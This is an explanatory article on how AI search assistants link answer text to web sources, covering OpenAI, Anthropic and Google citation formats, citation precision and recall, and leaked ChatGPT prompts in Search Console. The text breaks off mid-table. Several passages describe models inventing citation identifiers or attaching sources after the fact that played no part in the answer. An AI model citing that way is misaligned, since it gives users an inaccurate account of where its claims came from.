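# How AI search assistants link parts of their answers to web sources, and how reliable those links are

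## How an assistant searches, answers and cites

A search assistant is an AI system that searches the web, gives a language model text from the pages it finds, and returns a written answer with sources. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot all do this when web search is on. Google also builds two search assistants into its search engine: AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a separate tab for longer questions. The sources usually appear as small links next to particular sentences, like footnotes. Whether a link shows where the system found a statement depends on how the system produced the link, and readers cannot see most of that process.

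Few readers open the links. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits. Nearly all readers take the links on trust, so it matters what a link means.

### From question to answer

Google explains its own system to website owners with the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and the same example can illustrate the whole process.

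The system first decides whether to search. In OpenAI's main programming interface for developers, the model either calls the search tool or answers without it, depending on the prompt, although an older interface searches every time. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. An assistant may or may not search for the lawn question, since gardening advice is old and plentiful. Ordinary Google Search instead decides whether to show an AI answer at all. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that an overview appears when the company's systems expect it to be especially helpful and have high confidence in its quality, and that it may not appear for breaking news. An answer without sources may mean that no search took place, but the user isn't told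 why.

If a search goes ahead, the assistant rarely sends off the user's exact words. It writes search queries of its own, or sub-queries. For the lawn, Google's examples are a query about the best weedkillers, another about clearing weeds without chemicals and a third about keeping them from coming up at all. Its systems run such queries at the same time, a practice with the name query fan-out. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search company, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains. This step shapes the answer more than it may seem to. The user never mentioned chemicals, yet one of Google's three sub-queries goes looking for pages that avoid them. Some products expose a few sub-queries, but Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, treat those lists as lower bounds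 on what the system searched for. (They run a company that sells measurements of how often AI answers cite a site, and the paper is unusually frank about what such measurements miss.)

The search returns a set of results, and the model may then open some of the pages. OpenAI's reasoning models can run a search, open a page or look for a phrase within it, and use earlier results to refine later searches. The model doesn't always receive the same content a person would see on the page. Chen and colleagues put test pages on their own servers and asked several assistants about them. No service picked up content that appears only after the page runs JavaScript, the code that many sites use to fill in their text. xAI, the maker of Grok, fetched only the first half megabyte of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused stored copies, so an answer could reflect an outdated version for anywhere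 from 30 minutes to a day or more. These problems matter little for a question about weeds, but they would matter for one about a price or a product recall, and the answer doesn't show whether they occurred.

The model then receives only part of the collected text. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search material, and by default it caps the total that a research run can return. Anthropic lets Claude write and run code that filters the results before they enter the context window, the text a model can take in at once. The pages and passages that reach the model are the retrieved sources. A long university guide to lawn care might contribute a single paragraph, but the link in the answer leads to the whole guide, and the user can't see which paragraph the model received.

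The model writes the answer from these passages and from what it learned in training. This process is partly random. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeatedly sent the same questions to assistants from Perplexity, OpenAI and Google and found that the cited sources varied substantially between runs, even at ten-minute intervals.

In the last step, software turns the model's raw output into readable text with links. OpenAI requires developers to make those links prominent and clickable. ChatGPT adds a Sources button, which opens a list of cited sources (the pages that the answer shows as its sources) and "other relevant links". Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported that in May 2026 Google began placing more links close to the text they support. An answer often cites fewer pages than the system consulted. OpenAI's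 developer interface can return what the company describes as the complete list of addresses that the model consulted. Mehri and colleagues looked for a similar list in captured responses from Perplexity, Gemini, AI Overviews and the ChatGPT consumer app, but found no field that held both the cited sources and a wider pool from which the system had chosen them.

### Two ways to attach a source

A model can cite sources as it writes. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, describes how this works. The model receives each passage with a short identifier. After finishing a sentence, it writes a citation marker, a code containing the identifier of the passage meant to support that sentence. Software then replaces each marker with a link to the matching address. Because the model generates the markers along with the rest of the answer, they can also be wrong. The guide therefore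 recommends instructing the model never to invent identifiers and checking the citations before the reader sees them.

The other way is to write first and cite afterwards. The model drafts an answer without sources, and a separate step looks for pages that match the finished sentences. That step can compare each sentence with pages the system already has or run a new search for each claim. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes another variant, in which the system uses signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, to trace a sentence back to its sources.

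An assistant can search for sources and cite them at separate stages. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, sorts methods by when they obtain evidence. Among those that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before writing and 18% look for it afterwards; most of the rest work from documents that the user supplies. The survey notes that searching before writing does not by itself produce citations. Some mechanism has to add them, and a system can leave this until after it has written the answer from what it found.

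*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four collections of test questions and claims. On FEVER, a set of factual claims for checking, citing while writing reached 94% on the paper's measure of correctness but covered only 27% of the sources that the test's makers had listed as right. Citing afterwards reached 75% correctness and 74% coverage. On ALCE, a question-answering test, the most advanced method for citing afterwards did better on both measures, with 42% correctness against 21% and 75% coverage against 37%. Nearly all of these runs used one small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the assistants that people actually use.

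Public information about those assistants is uneven. OpenAI documents citation markers. Google wrote in 2025 that its models identify additional supporting pages while a response is being generated, and Google's *AI features and your website* repeated the point. That wording could describe either a system that picks links along with the text or one that matches links to text already written.

### Four questions about one link

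Suppose the lawn answer contains the sentence "Mowing high shades out weed seedlings", with a link. Anyone can check whether the link works by clicking it, and a program can check thousands of links. To check whether the page supports the claim, a person or a language model has to read the page and judge whether it states or plainly implies the claim. Reading the page can't show whether the model used it, because that depends on how the sentence was produced. Whether the page is trustworthy depends on who wrote it, what they know and whether they are selling something.

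Whether a link works, whether the page is reliable, whether it supports the claim and whether the answer came from it are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. For example, the model may have learned its mowing advice in training, and the system may then have attached a university page that happens to agree. The link works, and the page is reliable and supports the claim, but it played no part in the answer. Researchers call this post-rationalisation, and testing for it takes special experiments. A herbicide seller's blog might be the true source of a sentence about how safe the product is for pets, and support it word for word, but still be a poor reason to believe it. The model can also draw on a good page and misstate its content. If the system uses a stored copy, the page may have supported the claim when it was fetched, but the publisher may have corrected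 it before the reader visits.

OpenAI's guide has separate rules for relevance, accurate representation and trustworthiness, which suggests that satisfying one does not guarantee the others. It is hardest to tell from outside whether an assistant used the pages it retrieved to write its answer. Nelson Liu, who led an early audit of search assistants, said in Stanford HAI's article about the audit, *Generative Search Engines* (2023), "It's not clear how often these models directly rely on what was retrieved". Chen and colleagues note that when users find an error, they cannot tell whether the fault lies with the page, the retrieval or the model.

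### Citation precision and citation recall

Support is the easiest of these questions to measure by counting. The usual measures come from the same audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which used human readers. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim and count every statement about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", but leave out questions to the user and an assistant's remarks about itself.

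Partial support needs a rule. A page that backs only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's cited pages together back all of it and no single one of them does so alone. Otherwise it counts for nothing. With T_fs for the number of fully supporting citations, T_ps for the partial ones that pass this test, and N for all citations in the answer:

precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Here is an invented answer to the lawn question, with five sentences and six citations, labelled A to F.

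| Sentence | What a reader finds on each cited page | Citations that count | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weeds take hold where grass is thin. | A: the whole claim | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| 2. A selective herbicide kills dandelions and spares the grass. | B: the whole claim; C: a comparison of lawnmowers | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| 3. Autumn is the best season for spraying and reseeding. | D: spraying only; E: reseeding only | 2 of 2 | Yes |
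| 4. Mowing high shades out weed seedlings and saves water. | F: shading only | 0 of 1 | No |
| 5. Corn gluten meal stops weed seeds from sprouting. | No citation | None | No |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Pages D and F each support only half of a sentence. The citation to D counts because page E supports the other half, but the citation to F doesn't because no other cited page supports the rest of its sentence. Liu and colleagues also combine recall and precision into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 63% here.

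If the assistant attaches four pages to sentence 5 and one of them supports it, recall rises to 4/5, or 80%, but precision falls to 5/10, or 50%. In an extreme example from Liu and colleagues, an answer that cites every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. A strict filter that keeps only pages supporting a whole sentence on their own has the opposite effect. It leaves only A and B, which raises precision to 100% and lowers recall to 2/5, or 40%.

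Changing an answer doesn't always raise one measure and lower the other. Removing C and F raises precision to 100% and leaves recall unchanged. Removing only E lowers both measures to 40%, because D supports its sentence only in combination with E. If the assistant deletes sentences 4 and 5, recall rises to 100% and precision to 80%, though the remaining sentences are no better sourced than before. A precision figure quoted without recall could therefore describe a careful assistant or one that hardly cites, and even the two figures together can make an assistant look better because it leaves things out.

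The counting is also inexact. Many sentences hold several claims, and it is often unclear whether a link at the end of a paragraph covers the whole paragraph or only its last sentence. Not all researchers define precision and recall the same way, either. Saxena and colleagues calculate them by comparing an answer's citations with a list of reference sources, so citing a good page that is missing from the list counts as an error. Their percentages can't be compared directly with those of Liu and colleagues.

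### Where cited answers came from

Liu and colleagues trace the design of the products they audited to research systems of 2021 and 2022, among them OpenAI's WebGPT, Google's LaMDA, and GopherCite and Sparrow from DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time. By early 2023 several companies were offering cited answers to the public. Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four services: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They left out ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot, because neither gave in-line citations in March 2023. Average citation recall was 51.5% and average citation precision was 74.5%. Schreieder and colleagues counted 28 papers on the problem in 2023 and 96 in 2024.

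## What developers document about linking text to sources

Developers can build their own search assistants on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They send a question to the company's programming interface (API) and get back a structured response with many named fields, including the answer. Other fields may hold the sub-queries, the addresses of web pages and the span-to-source mapping, which links each span of the answer (a stretch of text with a definite start and end) to its cited sources. All three companies publish definitions of these fields and sample responses. Their documentation describes what developers receive, but ChatGPT, the Claude app and Google Search may work differently internally.

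### OpenAI's citation markers

In OpenAI's guide to citation formatting, the developer decides what the model can cite before it writes anything. The options are a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. A citation to a whole document only tells the reader which file to open. A line range leads to the exact words but is harder for models to produce correctly, so OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems.

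Each unit's identifier typically looks like turn0search0. The first number counts calls to the search tool and the second counts results within a call, both starting from zero, so turn1news2 is the third item from the second call. To cite an item, the model writes an opening character, the word "cite", a separator, the identifier and a closing character. The three special characters come from a range that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, leaves free for private use. They rarely appear in ordinary writing, so software can find the citation markers reliably.

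OpenAI recommends these characters because they "closely match the markers our models are trained on". Its models have learned to write citations as part of their text. The company warns that unfamiliar formats cause more citation errors, especially when a task is hard or the model can do only a little reasoning.

Suppose a model writes the sentence "Mowing high shades out weed seedlings.", then a space, then a marker for turn0search0. The sentence has 38 characters. Counting from zero, the space is at position 38 and the marker begins at 39. OpenAI publishes code that finds such markers, and it would produce this record:

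| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| raw | the complete marker, 19 characters long | what the model wrote |
| family | cite | the type of marker |
| source_ids | turn0search0 | the cited item, or several items |
| locator | none | an optional line range, such as L8-L13 |
| start | 39 | the position of the marker's first character |
| end | 58 | the position just after its last character |

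A second function removes the marker from the text. Neither function looks up the address for turn0search0, so the developer has to add that step.

The start and end positions locate the citation marker, but the record has no field for the text the citation is meant to support. Developers have to set a convention for that in their instructions to the model, and OpenAI's own sample instructions differ. One version puts citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, and another puts them at the end of the supported sentence. An auditor who doesn't know which convention a product follows can't be sure how much text a link is meant to support.

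The published code also checks only the form of an identifier. Any string of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores passes, so turn9search9 would pass even if the model had received only one search result. The error would appear when the software tried to look up the matching address. Following OpenAI's advice to check citations before display requires at least this lookup.

### OpenAI's web search records

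Developers who use OpenAI's own search tool don't need to parse anything. The response arrives with the links already listed, as in this sample from OpenAI's *Web search*:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | web_search_call | a step in the search |
| action: type | search | the kind of step |
| action: query | latest news about AI | the sub-query |
| text | an answer that begins "On March 6, 2025" | the answer itself |
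| annotations: type | url_citation | a citation of a web page |
| start_index, end_index | 2606, 2758 | a position in the answer |
| url, title | left blank in the sample | the cited page |

OpenAI's guide doesn't explain how its software creates url_citation records. They probably come from markers like the ones above, since a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Web Search API* reported an answer that contained a raw turn0search0 marker and was missing its url_citation record.

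The two positions in the sample enclose 152 characters, which could be a sentence or a link with a long address. The printed sample breaks off too early to tell, and OpenAI describes the positions in two ways. For its older Chat Completions interface, OpenAI defines them as the part of the response where the source was used, so they mark the claim. In its reference for the newer Responses interface, OpenAI defines end_index as the last character of the citation itself, so the positions may mark only the link, which by default is part of the answer's text. An auditor would then have to work out the claim from the text before the link.

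The logged search steps give more detail than the citations do. The record of a "search" action usually includes the query. When a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers) opens a page or looks for text within it, the log records an "open_page" or "find_in_page" action. The model may have seen only a short extract of a page that appears only in search results, but it could have seen much more of a page it opened. The log doesn't record what the model took from either.

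Developers have to request the list of consulted addresses, which comes in a field named "sources", while the citations are meant to show only the most relevant references. OpenAI also describes the list as everything retrieved during the search, which is a looser standard because a model can receive a page and not use it. If a search about lawn weeds returns ten pages, and the model opens two and cites one, then by OpenAI's description "sources" would hold all ten addresses, the log would show two open_page actions, and the answer would have one link. The sources field also includes live data feeds for sports, weather and finance, under labels such as oai-weather. It holds addresses and labels, so a developer who wants to know what a page contained has to fetch it separately, and the page may have changed since the search.

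### Anthropic's pointers into supplied text

Anthropic documents one citation system for files that developers supply and another for web search. The system for files gives the most complete mapping between text and sources of any described here, and is a useful comparison for the web search system.

According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences. Claude can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones, but nothing shorter than a sentence. Developers who want other units, such as list entries, can divide the text themselves. Claude writes its citations in an internal format, and software converts each one into a quotation and a location in the file.

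Anthropic's example is a file with two sentences, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When a user asks about the colours, the answer comes back in several blocks of text. One block holds the words "the grass is green", with this citation attached:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | char_location | the location is a range of characters |
| cited_text | "The grass is green. " | the passage in the file |
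| document_index | 0 | the first file supplied |
| document_title | Example Document | the file's title |
| start_char_index | 0 | where the passage begins |
| end_char_index | 20 | the position just after it ends |

The first sentence has 19 characters and is followed by a space, so the citation for the 16-character second sentence runs from position 20 to 36. These positions are in the source, whereas OpenAI's are in the answer. Anthropic doesn't need positions in the answer because it divides the answer into blocks and attaches each citation to a block. A reader can therefore see which words the citation covers and which sentence is supposed to support them. For PDFs, the citation gives only a range of pages.

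Software, not Claude, seems to write out the quotations. It fills in cited_text from the location, so Anthropic doesn't charge developers for that text as it does for text that Claude generates. A quotation filled in this way can't be misremembered, and the pointer can only lead to text that the developer supplied. When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, it quoted the head of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, as saying that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0%. A customer's remark in a product announcement is weak evidence, but this design should prevent invented sources. Anthropic also reported that the feature raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most systems that developers had built themselves, but the announcement did not explain how this was measured.

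Claude can cite only the main text of these files. Developers can add a title and background notes to a file, which Claude can read but not cite. If a developer writes in the notes that a contract expired in May, Claude can repeat the fact but can't cite the notes as its source. Claude also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.

### Anthropic's web search results

For web search, Anthropic prints a sample response about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon. It comes in the order in which the search happened:

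| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| query | claude shannon birth date | the sub-query |
| url, title | Wikipedia's article on Shannon | a search result |
| page_age | April 30, 2025 | when the site was last updated |
| encrypted_content | a long unreadable string | the content of the result |
| text | a sentence with Shannon's date and place of birth | a block of the answer |
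| cited_text | the opening of the article | up to 150 characters of the cited passage |
| encrypted_index | another unreadable string | a reference that Anthropic's system can read |

The developer can see the query and the list of results but can't read the page content, which arrives as an encrypted string. To continue the conversation, the developer has to send that string back unchanged, and Anthropic's system decrypts it so that Claude can read the search results again. A missing or altered string produces an error. The only text from the page that the developer can read is in cited_text.

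When Claude uses code to filter search results, it reads the code's output. The encrypted results contain only what went into the filter, so decrypting them might not be enough to show what Claude read. The response includes these filtered searches by default, but developers can tell Anthropic's system to leave them out, including the queries.

### Why a valid pointer doesn't guarantee support

In the Shannon sample, a correct link leaves a claim partly unconfirmed. The answer says Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The quotation gives his dates of birth and death and begins a list of professions, then stops in the middle of a word at exactly 150 characters, without mentioning Petoskey. The rest of the cited passage or the full article may well name the town, but nobody can check that from the response alone. A judge who saw only the quotation would mark the claim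 as half supported, but might mark it as fully supported after opening the page.

A pointer is valid if it leads to a source that the system had. Software can verify that by looking up an identifier or a position, but neither OpenAI's published parsing code nor Anthropic's conversion step compares the meaning of the claim with that of the source. Suppose a supplied leaflet contains the sentence "This weedkiller is safe for pets once the spray has dried." If the model writes that the weedkiller is safe for pets and cites that sentence, the pointer is valid and the quotation is exact, but the answer omits that the spray must dry first, which a pet owner needs to know.

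The software also can't force the model to cite sources. In its method for extracting data from files, Anthropic advises developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. It warns that telling the model to answer only in JSON, a common data format, may result in few citations or none. The OpenAI forum user who reported missing links also traced the problem to a request for a fixed data format.

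Google's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a separate service for developers that takes a text and a set of facts and decides, sentence by sentence, whether the facts support the text. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to write from.) In Google's example, a sentence names the company's two founders correctly but gives 1975 as its founding year, and the service counts the whole sentence as unsupported. The check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot could run it on every answer. It tests whether the facts support the text, which a pointer to a source does not establish, but its automated verdicts can also be wrong.

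### Google's grounding records

Google uses the word "grounding" for basing an answer on retrieved sources. In its older format, a response from its Gemini models carries a block of grounding metadata next to the answer. Google illustrates this with the question "Who won the euro 2024?", about the men's European football championship:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| webSearchQueries | "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024" | the sub-queries |
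| groundingChunks, item 0 | aljazeera.com | a source |
| groundingChunks, item 1 | uefa.com | a source |
| groundingSupports, first entry | positions 0 to 85, chunk 0 | links the first sentence to Al Jazeera |
| groundingSupports, second entry | positions 86 to 210, chunks 0 and 1 | links the second sentence to both sites |

Each support marks a segment of the answer and lists the numbers of the source chunks that go with it. When Gemini answers without searching, this metadata is absent.

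Google's *GroundingMetadata* defines a web "chunk" as holding an address, a title and a domain, but not the page's text. A chunk from a developer's own document store also has a field for the text. Like Anthropic, Google therefore returns source text freely when it comes from the developer's files, but sparingly or not at all when it comes from the web.

Older Gemini models also gave each link a confidence score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the source supported the claim. Google stopped filling in this field with Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's and Anthropic's citation records have no equivalent field, so developers now receive strong and weak links in the same form.

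It is also unclear what it means when a chunk is listed but no support refers to it. A developer asked on a Google forum whether such chunks had informed the answer (lambdalove, in *How to understand the JSON returned from Gemini with respect to citations*). Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a private document store, had listed five documents but linked its answer to only two, each with a confidence score of 0.99. One reply said the model had used all five, and another said it had used only the two. Google defines a chunk as a supporting reference retrieved from the source, which is consistent with both replies.

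Google's newer format lists the steps of a response in order. The sample begins with a short summary of the model's reasoning, followed by a search call with a single query, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The answer comes next, with citation records called url_citation, the name OpenAI also uses. Each record gives a page address, a title, and start and end positions. The addresses lead directly to Al Jazeera and UEFA, whereas those in the older sample were on a Google domain. The search result in the new sample contains only the code for a box of search suggestions, and there is no separate list of chunks, so a developer can see which pages Gemini cited but not which others it found.

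### Recounting the Euro 2024 example

Google's sample answer is short enough to check by hand. Its first sentence is "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final." It has 56 characters, including spaces and the full stop. Google counts the start position from zero and puts the end position just past the last character, so the first segment should run from 0 to 56. The second sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, has 69 characters and comes after a space at position 56, so it should run from 57 to 126.

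| Segment | By hand | Older format | Newer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0–56 | 0–85 | 0–56 |
| Second sentence | 57–126 | 86–210 | 57–124 |

Both samples contain errors. The older one places the end of the second sentence 84 characters beyond the end of the answer. With these numbers, Google's code for inserting a link at the end of each segment would put the Al Jazeera link inside the word "record", after the "r". The newer sample stops two characters early, which cuts "title." to "titl", but Google still prints the complete sentence as the expected output.

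Someone probably assembled the example from different responses, which would explain the error. The answer that Google prints with links inserted has link numbers up to five, although the record lists two sources, and its wording differs slightly from the text in the record. The unit of counting can't explain the error, because every character in this answer takes exactly one byte and the count is 126 whether you count bytes or characters. The unit would matter for other text, since Google defines the older positions in bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two, and most Japanese characters take three.

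The manual's example is invented, so it is not evidence that live responses contain wrong positions. Links can still be misplaced, because the positions are measured in bytes and Google's sample code for the older format treats them as characters. The Spanish sentence "España ganó la Eurocopa 2024." has 29 characters but 31 bytes, since "ñ" and "ó" take two bytes each. Code that counts 31 characters places the link after the first letter of the next sentence. A Japanese sentence of 30 characters can take up 90 bytes, so its link could land two sentences too late. Parallel, a company that supplies web search for Gemini, warns developers about this mistake. It adds that when an answer comes in several parts, positions count from the start of the part they are in, not the start of the answer.

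Google's page on the newer format doesn't state a unit, and its code samples are inconsistent. The Python sample cuts the text by character, while the Go sample cuts it by byte because that is how Go slices text. The results match for an English answer without special characters but differ for the Spanish sentence, so at least one sample must be wrong there.

A misplaced link of this kind would look to a reader or auditor like a source that doesn't support its claim, even if the model had matched the source and claim correctly. Auditors who work only from displayed answers can't tell a misplaced link from a source that the model matched to the wrong claim.

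### How Google describes the links in Search

AI Overviews and AI Mode have no public record like the ones above, so the main evidence is what Google tells website owners. Google said in an earlier statement that its models find extra supporting pages while generating a response. If so, those pages can't have shaped any text the model had already written. Google didn't say how many links come from that stage, or whether the model reads those pages before it finishes.

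Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* gave a fuller account in November 2026. Schwartz (2026) reproduced its main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For an AI Overview, Google's systems first check that the ranked search results are relevant, then give the model snippets from those pages as a basis for the overview. The model may also run related searches. It then writes the response from the results and cites pages that support the information in it, a step Google calls corroboration.

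The new account makes a separate matching step more plausible than the older statement did, but doesn't establish that there is one. In Google's description, the system composes the answer and then cites sources, and the word "corroboration" suggests that those sources confirm text already written. But the model composes from web results, so a page could be both the basis of a sentence and its corroboration. The summary is also meant for website owners, and may present the steps in sequence only for clarity.

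Google explains more clearly how the last stage works, when its systems choose which supporting links to display. They weigh relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. A page can therefore support an answer and still go unlinked because the screen is full or because similar sites already appear. OpenAI's guide similarly suggests that developers who want better sourcing can instruct the model to draw on a range of websites and to take more than half of its citations from widely recognised outlets.

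### What each interface reveals

Other companies also use OpenAI's format. Microsoft offers the same search tool through Azure, its cloud service, and its sample code looks for the same web_search_call records. Parallel's *Citations* adopts "OpenAI-style" url_citation records so that existing software can work with them without changes. Parallel defines the two positions as marking the span of the answer that the source supports, which is more definite than OpenAI's wording. The positions may therefore mean different things in the two companies' records, even though software can read both in the same way.

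The companies also differ on what a citation is meant to show. OpenAI defines a url_citation as a reference to a web resource "used to generate a model response". Google defines its links by whether a source supports the claim. Anthropic has described its citations both as the passages that Claude uses and as the passages that support each claim. No field in any of these formats records whether the model relied on a source, so developers have to take the word "used" on trust. Researchers needed captured responses and experiments to test whether such fields contain what their names suggest.

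The table compares what developers can see. "Supplied files" refers to Anthropic's system for documents, where no web search takes place.

| Interface | Search queries | Pages found but not cited | Text from the source | Position in the answer | Position in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web search | Usually | Addresses, on request | None with a citation | Start and end, with two definitions | None |
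| Anthropic, web search | Yes, unless the developer excludes filtered searches | Address and title, with the same exception | Up to 150 characters per citation; the rest encrypted | A separate block of text | Encrypted |
| Anthropic, supplied files | Not applicable | Not applicable | The full cited passage | A separate block of text | Characters, pages or blocks |
| Google, older format | Yes | Possibly, as chunks without a link | None for web pages | Start and end, in bytes | None for web pages |
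| Google, newer format | Yes | None in the sample | None in the sample | Start and end, unit not stated | None |

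## What leaked queries and stray citation codes show

Some of the searches behind ordinary users' chats have become public by accident. Since 2025, website owners have found what look like messages to chatbots in the traffic reports they get from Google, and people have pasted AI-written answers into web pages with the citation codes still in them. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real use, but nobody collected it for research, so investigators have to work out what each piece of text is and how it got there.

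### What website owners see in Search Console

Google Search Console shows website owners how their pages perform in Google's search results. For each query, an owner can see how often a link to the site appeared (its impressions), how often people clicked it and its average position. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, a link on an ordinary results page earns an impression even if the user never scrolls down to it. Owners can therefore read queries from people who never visited their site.

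Google hides rare queries from site owners to protect privacy. According to Google's *A deep dive into Search Console performance data filtering and limits* (2022), the text of a query stays hidden unless more than a few dozen users issue it within two to three months. Hidden queries still count towards the chart totals, according to Google's *Performance report (Search results)*, so owners can tell that some are missing. Under the privacy rule, a message that one person sent a chatbot once should never appear.

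### ChatGPT prompts in other people's reports

Such messages appeared in September 2025. Jason Packer, founder of the analytics firm Quantable, investigated them with web consultant Slobodan Manić. As heise reported in *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, Packer counted 200 entries that were much longer than normal searches and read like prompts to a chatbot. All 200 began with a ChatGPT web address, and some were very personal.

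That address explains why the prompts reached some sites and not others. According to TechSpot, it belonged to a page on OpenAI's website, and Google split it into the search words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt". Sites that ranked well for those words came up in the results, largely regardless of the prompt's subject, so the whole query, including the prompt, appeared in their reports. A message to ChatGPT about a problem at work could have reached the owner of a site about AI tools. Owners of sites that don't rank for those words would have seen few such entries or none, so the total can't be estimated by scaling up Packer's 200.

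Packer and Manić traced the address to a fault in one version of ChatGPT's prompt box that apparently put the page's address in front of the user's text. This version also had a setting, "hints=search", that made ChatGPT search the web for nearly every prompt. After OpenAI responded, Packer concluded that ChatGPT had failed to rewrite the prompts into search terms and sent them out whole.

Packer repeated that explanation in the Hacker News discussion that vlod started with *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*, and added that his research shows that the error existed, not how to reproduce it. TechSpot wrote that the two men spent weeks reproducing the issue, which is more than Packer claims. The explanation is therefore a reconstruction that fits the entries well, but nobody outside OpenAI has watched a prompt being entered and then appearing in Search Console.

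Packer also concluded that someone had run these prompts as ordinary Google searches to get results for ChatGPT, because searches through a private connection to Google would not show up in Search Console. Earlier reports that OpenAI scrapes Google, using software to copy its public results pages, supported this conclusion. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about how Google counts private searches. It also doesn't establish who ran the prompts, and Packer allowed that they might have passed through another company that handles Google searches for ChatGPT. He thought the entries were very likely, but not certainly, ChatGPT prompts.

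OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica that it knew of the problem and had fixed an error that temporarily affected how it routed some searches. The company gave no figure for the scale, describing it only as a "small number of search queries". BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*, which quotes that description, notes that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied scraping Google. Packer and Manić said they didn't know whether the fix stops every leak of this kind or only the one tied to that address.

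The leak contains hardly any evidence about how ChatGPT words its sub-queries, because the entries were the users' own words, which escaped when the rewriting step failed. If ChatGPT's ordinary sub-queries also go to Google, they arrive as a few plain search terms with no address in front, and site owners could not tell them apart from other people's searches. So even if the strange entries stopped, that would not show that ChatGPT had stopped using Google. An experimenter who controls a web page can test more directly whether ChatGPT uses Google.

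### Who can read a forwarded prompt

The people who wrote these prompts presumably thought they were sharing them only with OpenAI, but the text also went to Google, to the owners of any sites that came up in the results, and possibly to an intermediary company. Users couldn't find out which site owners had received it, and TechSpot points out that they can't delete an entry from someone else's Search Console report.

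404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes an earlier exposure, a collection of chats that users had set to share publicly and that Google then indexed. Many of those users may have misunderstood the setting, but they had turned it on themselves. In the Search Console case, as far as Packer could tell, the users had only typed a prompt.

Google's filter for rare queries should have caught the prompts. Packer wrote on Hacker News that Google had built the filter for keyword searches and that it "wasn't very effective" here, though he didn't know why. This failure is probably the most worrying part of the episode, because the filter is the last protection once a prompt has reached Google.

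Fixing the error doesn't remove the privacy risk, because a search assistant still has to send something to a search engine. When another user asked whether companies with strict privacy needs could safely turn on web search, Packer advised against it. Even a properly rewritten query can reveal what a person wants to know. The assistant might shorten a long message about a diagnosis and a difficult manager to the name of the illness and "sick leave rights". That query is much less identifying, but it is still sensitive if the search company can connect it to a person or an employer.

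### "Yes go on"

In early August 2026 Anastasia Kourou, who works in search engine optimisation (SEO), posted a screenshot of a Search Console report with the odd queries "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing". John Mueller of Google replied that the general report includes data from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and linked to the documentation. According to the documentation, a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a new query, and Search Console attributes every link in the new response to that query. If a user types "yes go on" and the next answer links to a page, the page's owner can see an impression for "yes go on" in the report.

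Mueller's reply confirmed how such entries can arise, but not where Kourou's three came from. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* (2026) says people "have to assume" they came from AI Mode. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) lists impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates for the newer report on AI features, but no queries. The queries appear only in the general report among ordinary searches, and GSQi's *How Google's AI Mode Is Tracked In Google Search Console* notes that nothing there marks a follow-up, so site owners have to go by the wording.

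The most detailed attempt to do so is Suganthan Mohanadasan's *Yes, Go On* (2026). Mohanadasan, who co-founded an SEO agency, took sixteen months of queries from his own site and sorted them with hand-written rules applied in a fixed order, putting each query into the first group it matched. He judged that 1,127 of the queries, with 20,300 impressions in total, were not normal typed searches.

| Group | Example | Who or what probably wrote it | Impressions, where stated |
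|---|---|---|---|
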